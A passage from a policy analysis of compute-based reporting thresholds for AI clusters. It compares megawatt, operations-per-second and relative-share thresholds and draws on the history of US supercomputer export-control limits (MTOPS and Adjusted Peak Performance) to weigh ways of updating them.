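If chips do 1.6 times more work per watt each year, a fixed threshold in megawatts allows about four times as much computing capacity after three years (1.6^3 = 4.1). A fixed threshold in operations per second instead covers smaller buildings each year. The table starts from H100s at full power and compares a 50 MW threshold with the one in Biden's order.

| Year | Capacity of a 50 MW site, in H100-equivalents | Power needed for 10^20 operations per second |
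|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,400 | 161 MW |
| 1 | 50,200 | 101 MW |
| 2 | 80,400 | 63 MW |
| 3 | 128,600 | 39 MW |

At the start, a 50 MW site has less than a third of the computing capacity in Biden's threshold, but by the third year a site of that size exceeds it. A cluster at the threshold would then need only 39 MW, about the average power capacity of the 403 large American data centres in the Harvard-led study of electricity use.

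The true rate of growth in work per watt depends on which operations one counts. Nvidia's specifications imply that from the H100 of 2022 to the GB300 of 2025, work per watt rose by a factor of 1.7 at 16-bit precision, 2.5 in total processing performance (TPP), and 5 if each chip runs at its fastest precision without sparsity. That is annual growth of about 18, 35 and 71 per cent, so the assumed 60 per cent is higher than two of the three. Because BIS didn't name a precision, its threshold could have drifted at any of these rates.

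A threshold set as a number of chips also goes out of date, because newer chips are faster. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for chip speed, but the threshold then works the same way as one set in operations per second, so it covers more owners every year as clusters grow.

That growth has been fast. Oracle's planned cluster would have roughly 20 times the 16-bit speed of xAI's first Memphis cluster. Epoch AI's database of 86 sites gives a rough idea of how common such clusters have become. If the database covers 44 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, and each chip is equivalent to one H100, the average site would have the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s. The true average is probably higher, because most newer chips are faster than an H100. But a few very large sites raise the average, so many of the 86 are probably still below the threshold.

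Paperwork increases as more owners cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms and data are a reason to lower it because, as Scher and colleagues note, they make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable over time. An agency that updates its threshold only for faster hardware would not account for these improvements.

### The supercomputer thresholds

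The United States faced the same problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of powerful computers because buyers could use them to design weapons. It set the limits by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the thresholds. The first two figures in the table are general definitions of a high-performance computer, and the rest are the levels above which sales to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

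| Year announced | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The last figure is nearly a thousand times the first, which amounts to doubling every year for a decade. Without the increases, the rule would have classed most new desktop computers in 2004 as high-performance computers, since they ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold.

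Officials often adjusted the threshold to match computers already on sale. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, and a popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department held that controls could be effective only above the level of computers freely available from other countries. A study behind the mid-1990s changes, which GAO also described, found that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much and become less effective over time.

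Export controls have a reason to raise their thresholds when other countries sell the same computers, because a ban achieves little if the buyer can get one elsewhere. That reason doesn't apply to a reporting rule, since a report on a large cluster is just as informative if the same chips are sold abroad.

Congress tried to slow the increases by requiring the President to justify each one in advance. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain threshold, much like a reporting requirement, and increases to that threshold had a six-month waiting period. President Clinton announced an increase in July 1999 and put it into effect in February 2000. On the same day, he announced the next increase, which took effect on August 14. He announced another 16 days later. The government almost always considered the threshold in force out of date.

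The unit of measurement, MTOPS, was a deeper problem than the level of the threshold. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that government experts and industry representatives agreed MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed a licence. Buyers could connect ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold was 28,000. Raising the threshold for single machines would not have solved this problem. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring such clusters created "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, added that the clusters were easier to build than to operate, so their theoretical speed overstated what a buyer could do with them.

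The government replaced the measure in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted low-precision operations, which cheap processors had begun to do very quickly for video and sound. Counting them overstated some computers' usefulness for science by up to a factor of two. Officials had considered counting processors, or adding memory and network speed to the formula, but rejected these options because each was hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

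The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only operations with at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. The count is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The threshold was 0.75, which a computer without vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion of these operations per second.

That solved the problem of 2006 but makes the measure useless for AI. An H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second outside its specialised matrix circuits, so with the lower multiplier a single chip scores about 10, more than 13 times the 2006 threshold. A GB300 GPU is a much better AI chip, but it does only about 1.4 trillion and scores about 0.4, because Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit speed in favour of low-precision arithmetic. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the measure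 ranks the two chips in the wrong order. A rule that counts 16-bit operations today could fail in the same way if manufacturers stop prioritising 16-bit speed.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised how officials had chosen the 0.75 threshold. GAO could not determine why the agencies had preferred it to the alternatives, because they had not documented their steps. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The agencies replied that they had compared data from industry, universities and intelligence sources, and that technology was changing too fast for a complete study of military uses to be practical. GAO agreed that technology was changing fast, but noted that a computer the US government considers out of date could still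 have a military use for another country.

The new threshold did not last either. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated their export controls, had set it and kept raising it. The United States adopted one increase in 2011, more than a year after the group agreed to it in December 2009. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2012) records another, and Bureau of Industry and Security rules (2014, 2016) made two more.

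### Ways to update a threshold

Biden's order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to update the threshold, and BIS promised to do so "as necessary and appropriate". This lets officials respond to changes that no formula anticipates, such as a new number format, but it also lets them do nothing for years, since they have no deadline and no required test.

Officials may also forget to update a number. One old provision exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review. When the general control level rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify, but the exemption stayed in the regulations. BIS admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it. Stating the number in one place and having every other clause refer to it would prevent this. An annual decision with published reasons would help with the delay, though GAO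 found several of the President's reports to Congress on past increases inadequate, and the increases went ahead anyway.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has a faster procedure for emergencies. The head of its technical body could change the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block a lower threshold, even while preparing to break the treaty. If the threshold fell from 16 H100s to eight the day after governments updated their registers, the change could lapse two months before the next update, and no register would ever list the smaller clusters. An emergency change therefore needs its own filing deadline, perhaps of ten days.

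A scheduled index would raise the threshold by a fixed percentage each year, which would avoid an argument over each update. Owners could plan for the increases, and officials couldn't forget to make them. But the percentage is a forecast of hardware improvement, and errors compound. If the law raised the threshold by 60 per cent a year and hardware improved by only 35 per cent, the threshold would be 2.3 times too high after five years. Even a perfect hardware forecast would leave out better training methods, which might call for a lower threshold. An index is easier to defend if its only aim is to keep the number of reports manageable.

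The remaining option is a relative threshold, such as a share of the world's computing capacity. If each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were equivalent to one H100, 0.5 per cent of the total would be 101,000, almost exactly Biden's threshold. No more than 200 owners could each hold that share at once, however large the industry became. Imperfect data would be a fairly small problem, because missing a million chips would move the threshold by only about 5 per cent.

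A relative threshold would make an owner's duty to report depend on how much hardware everyone else had bought. If world capacity doubled, the threshold would rise to 202,000 H100s, and a company with 150,000 would no longer have to report, although it could still do 10^26 operations in under three weeks. The threshold would therefore identify the industry's leaders but be a poor guide to who could train a dangerous model.

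Covering only the largest 50 sites would have the same weakness, and owners would not know their own rank. In 2006, officials relied partly on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, to judge what was available worldwide. GAO objected that owners supplied the figures and that the government had not shown it had verified them. The Commerce Department answered that the ranking's organisers made random checks and that exaggeration would damage a manufacturer's reputation. This answer is less reassuring for a reporting rule, because an owner who wanted to avoid reporting would understate its capacity, and entering a public ranking is voluntary.

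An agency could avoid the uncertainty by collecting short forms from everyone above a low fixed threshold, using them to calculate the relative threshold each autumn, and publishing it as a specific number for the following year. It could also cap the threshold at the capacity needed to complete a training run of concern in, say, 100 days. For a run of 10^26 operations, that cap would be about 29,000 H100s, so it would apply instead of the 101,000 that a 0.5 per cent share would give today.
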